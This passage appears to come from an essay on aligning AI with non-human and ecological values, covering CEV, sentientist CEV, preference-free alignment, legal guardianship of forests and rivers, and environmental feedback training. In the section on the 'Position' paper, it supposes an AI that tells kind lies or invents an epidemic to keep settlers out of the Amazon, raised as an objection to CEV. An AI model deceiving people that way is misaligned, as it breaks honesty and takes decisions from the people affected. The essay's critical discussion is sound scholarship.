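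Yudkowsky named three problems he expected the calculation to run into. *Spread* means that nobody can predict what someone would want. For example, whether people would prefer a wild Amazon or a carefully tended one might depend on decisions they haven't made yet. *Muddle* means that someone's wishes contradict each other, as when villagers would resent either getting a nature reserve or not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the people whose wishes it was based on.

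All three should make the AI much slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". If the AI extrapolates people so far that their future selves want the Amazon replaced with a single species, for reasons people today couldn't follow, it shouldn't do it. If those future selves were horrified by the idea, it should listen. When the wishes are too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. This caution suits a rainforest, since nobody can bring back an extinct species, but it is less suited to the rest of Flint's thought experiment, in which the AI was also supposed to do something about disease and violence.

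Under CEV, a value function inferred from the forest would be at most evidence for people to consider. Extrapolating the forest's own volition would be harder to check. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, and imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. A builder can at least explain a short extrapolation to a real Fred and see whether he agrees, but she can only observe a rainforest.

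Not everyone thinks there is a single human volition to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI should help people discover, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Both papers may well be right, though nobody knows how much disagreement would survive ideal reflection. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to find a shared volition to fail "visibly and safely" if people's wishes turned out too chaotic. The builder would then still have no instructions for what to do with the forest.

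*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that CEV is "volitional all the way down". An AI following CEV would tell a kind lie if it concluded that idealised people would approve. It might invent an epidemic to keep settlers out of the Amazon. The paper proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override, arguing that nearly any set of goals needs these to succeed. These standards would prevent the AI from inventing an epidemic, but an honest and competent AI could still plant eucalyptus.

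### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from human beings, whereas Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes starting from all sentient beings, present and future. This version, *Sentientist* CEV, aims at what they would agree that they want after much longer reflection in better conditions.

The argument for it compares ordinary CEV to an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men. Hardly anyone would accept such an AI, because men might not want women's interests to count equally, even on reflection. Under ordinary CEV, a frog is in the same position as those women, since its interests count only as far as people turn out to care about them. Moret thinks the frog's prospects are worse, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already run factory farms for the sake of taste. Stuart Russell,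 the co-author of the first IRL paper, replies that human preferences already include some concern for animals, and that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares about them more than people do. But a man in 1800 could have used much the same argument against giving women's interests more weight than men already gave them.

Moret's AI would build a model of each animal's mind and extrapolate the model, without changing the animal. The AI would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Beings that don't exist yet would count once they existed. The alternative, counting all the beings that would exist after the AI acts, has a loophole, because the AI could create a vast number of digital minds that want something trivial and then give it to them.

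Yudkowsky has objected that including animals could lead to results that people wouldn't like. In an online discussion, Moret replied that the AI would follow what the animals would want after reflection rather than what they want now. A jaguar's present appetite for peccaries, for example, wouldn't by itself determine what the AI did. Moret admits, though, that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after reflection.

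This reply makes the outcome less alarming but harder to connect with jaguars. CEV partly involves being more the people we wished we were, and Fred, for example, wishes he were less hateful. As far as anyone knows, a frog has no opinion about what sort of frog it would like to be, so whoever writes the procedure has to supply one. Moret correctly points out that people can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. But people can say something about how they would want someone else to do it.

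The jaguars and peccaries might agree on very little, but both would presumably oppose burning the forest down. Yudkowsky asked for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that agreement could be enough to protect the forest while leaving everything else about its future open.

The harder objection is that choosing whom to extrapolate is already one of the value judgments the builder had hoped to avoid. Moret accepts this and cites Seth Baum's list of decisions that designers can't leave to the AI: whose views count, how to identify them, and how to combine them. *Why current language models should align*, by the animal advocacy group Animal Ethics, says more bluntly that "there is no neutral alignment". The objection also applies to sentientist CEV, since someone who shares Leopold's land ethic could ask why it includes every mosquito but not the forest.

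Some choices are still better than others, and the comparison with men shows that people can recognise a bad one. The comparison gives a strong reason to count animals' interests directly, but a much weaker reason to extrapolate what they would want, since an AI could spare frogs pain without guessing what a much cleverer frog would choose.

### Dropping preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning and both versions of CEV are ways of finding out what somebody wants. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this is the wrong place to start, even with people. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout AI research: that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, that being rational means maximising one, that an AI serves a person by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people by adding up their preferences.

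A utility function has to rank every option against every other. Suppose someone offers a woman 100,000 reais for the grove her grandfather planted, and she can't say whether she would rather have the grove or the money. If she valued the two equally, one more real would make her choose the money. It doesn't, because she isn't comparing them on a single scale. Tan and colleagues mention alternatives that allow for this, such as giving an option a range of values instead of one number. They also hold that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and change them when the reasons change, which a record of her choices would leave out.

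A reward function inferred for a forest will assign one number to a hectare of palms and another to a hectare of hardwoods, and so rank them, whether or not anything about the forest corresponds to that ranking.

Tan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that fit an AI's social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. They imagine many AI systems with different jobs rather than one that runs the world. In the Amazon, one system might warn of fires and another might help settle land claims. The fire system would have to meet standards such as not missing a fire near a village, and the land-claims system would have to meet standards such as treating both parties alike. Neither would need a score for every possible state of the forest.

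Negotiating an agreement that people would endorse on reflection seems a more promising way to handle a disagreement between villagers, ecologists and a government than adding up their utilities. Its weak point is that monkeys and the forest can't negotiate, so their share in the agreement depends on who speaks for them.

### Speaking for a forest

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature, or Pachamama, the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its cycles. Any person or community can go to court on its behalf. *Beyond Human Values* (Morris and Peng) reports that litigants relied on these rights in at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016, and that courts upheld them in nine.

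The best-known case came later and concerned Los Cedros, a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador. A state mining company had permission to explore for metals in much of the forest, but in 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the permits violated the forest's rights and cancelled them. The judges considered which species lived there, how likely they were to die out, and how little anyone knew about what mining would do to them. They held that this uncertainty was a reason for caution where the harm might be irreversible, and they reached their decision without needing to know what the forest was trying to achieve.

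New Zealand has gone further in appointing people to speak for nature. The Te Urewera Act of 2014 made a forested national park on the North Island a legal person that owns itself. A board acts in its name, and most board members now come from Tūhoe, the Māori people whose homeland it is. In 2017 Parliament also made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two official representatives who have a legal duty to act for it. A port on the river still got permission to dredge in 2025, but the process had to take the river's legal standing into account.

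The choice of guardians matters more than the declaration of legal personhood. Morris and Peng contrast the Whanganui with the Ganga and Yamuna, which an Indian court declared legal persons in 2017. The court named as guardians serving officials from the administration that had failed for decades to control the pollution. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later.

A forest's guardian applies a standard that other people have written down, so she doesn't have to infer a goal from the forest's behaviour, and those people can argue with her about the standard. In 2022, the body that manages Te Urewera from day to day began demolishing old huts there. A Tūhoe man went to court, and the judge ordered a halt while the case went ahead. When a builder gives an AI an inferred reward function, nobody is in a position to challenge it like this unless the builder creates such a role.

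Still, the standards involve choices of their own. A right to regenerate one's cycles favours a forest that returns to its old state over one that becomes something new, much as a reward fitted to past recoveries would. Guardianship of a forest also lacks a check that guardianship of a child has. A child can later say whether she is glad of what her guardian decided, whereas only people, and perhaps some of the animals, could regret a mistake by a forest's guardians.

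### Feedback from the Earth

Several groups want AI developers to consider more than human interests. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that some techniques for giving an AI human values don't work for non-humans, and suggests a principle under which the main purpose of AI would be the flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment. Developers would still have to decide what to do when those aims conflict, for example when a deer eats the last seedlings of a rare tree. By 2025 Compassion in Machine Learning had produced a test of whether language models show compassion towards animals. In a proposal written during a 2025–26 fellowship, Morris and Peng call for a similar test of environmental reasoning, run by an organisation independent of AI companies. It would check, for example, whether a model mentions environmental harm without being asked.

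They also propose training models by *reinforcement learning from Earth feedback*, which would take account of what keeps the planet's systems stable as well as what people prefer. The evidence would come from scientific limits on things such as climate change and fresh water use, computer models of the Earth, Indigenous knowledge shared with the communities' consent, databases of the environmental effects of products, and sensors. If a manager asked such an AI how to maximise a factory's profit, it would show her several plans, with the effects of each on carbon, water and wildlife, and let her choose.

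Leaving the choice to her is the best part of the proposal. The risk of ending up with a plantation returns once a developer trains a model on a reward built from these measurements. If the reward depended on tree cover in satellite images, for instance, rows of eucalyptus might score as well as old forest. Morris and Peng acknowledge that nobody can combine carbon, extinctions and fresh water into a single signal without making value judgments, and that a model might learn to talk about ecological limits without reasoning about them.

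Environmental treaties are one place to look for evidence that measurement can work. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer with regular scientific assessments, limits that countries tightened as the evidence came in, and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. The Convention on Biological Diversity had vaguer targets and no real means of enforcing them, and the world fully met none of its twenty targets for 2020. A rainforest looks much more like the biodiversity case. Scientists can measure the thickness of the ozone layer, and nearly everyone wants it thicker, but no single number describes how well the Amazon is doing.

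One reader of the proposal wasn't sure that anything besides people and other sentient beings has values, and asked whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change. Morris and Peng can avoid that question, because scientists can study what a system needs to stay stable, and people can want stability without assuming that the Earth does. But they would then have to say which kind of stability people should want. If the Amazon keeps drying, sensors will show which trees are dying and models may predict which ones would survive in their place, but people will still have to decide whether to water the existing forest or plant the trees that would survive.
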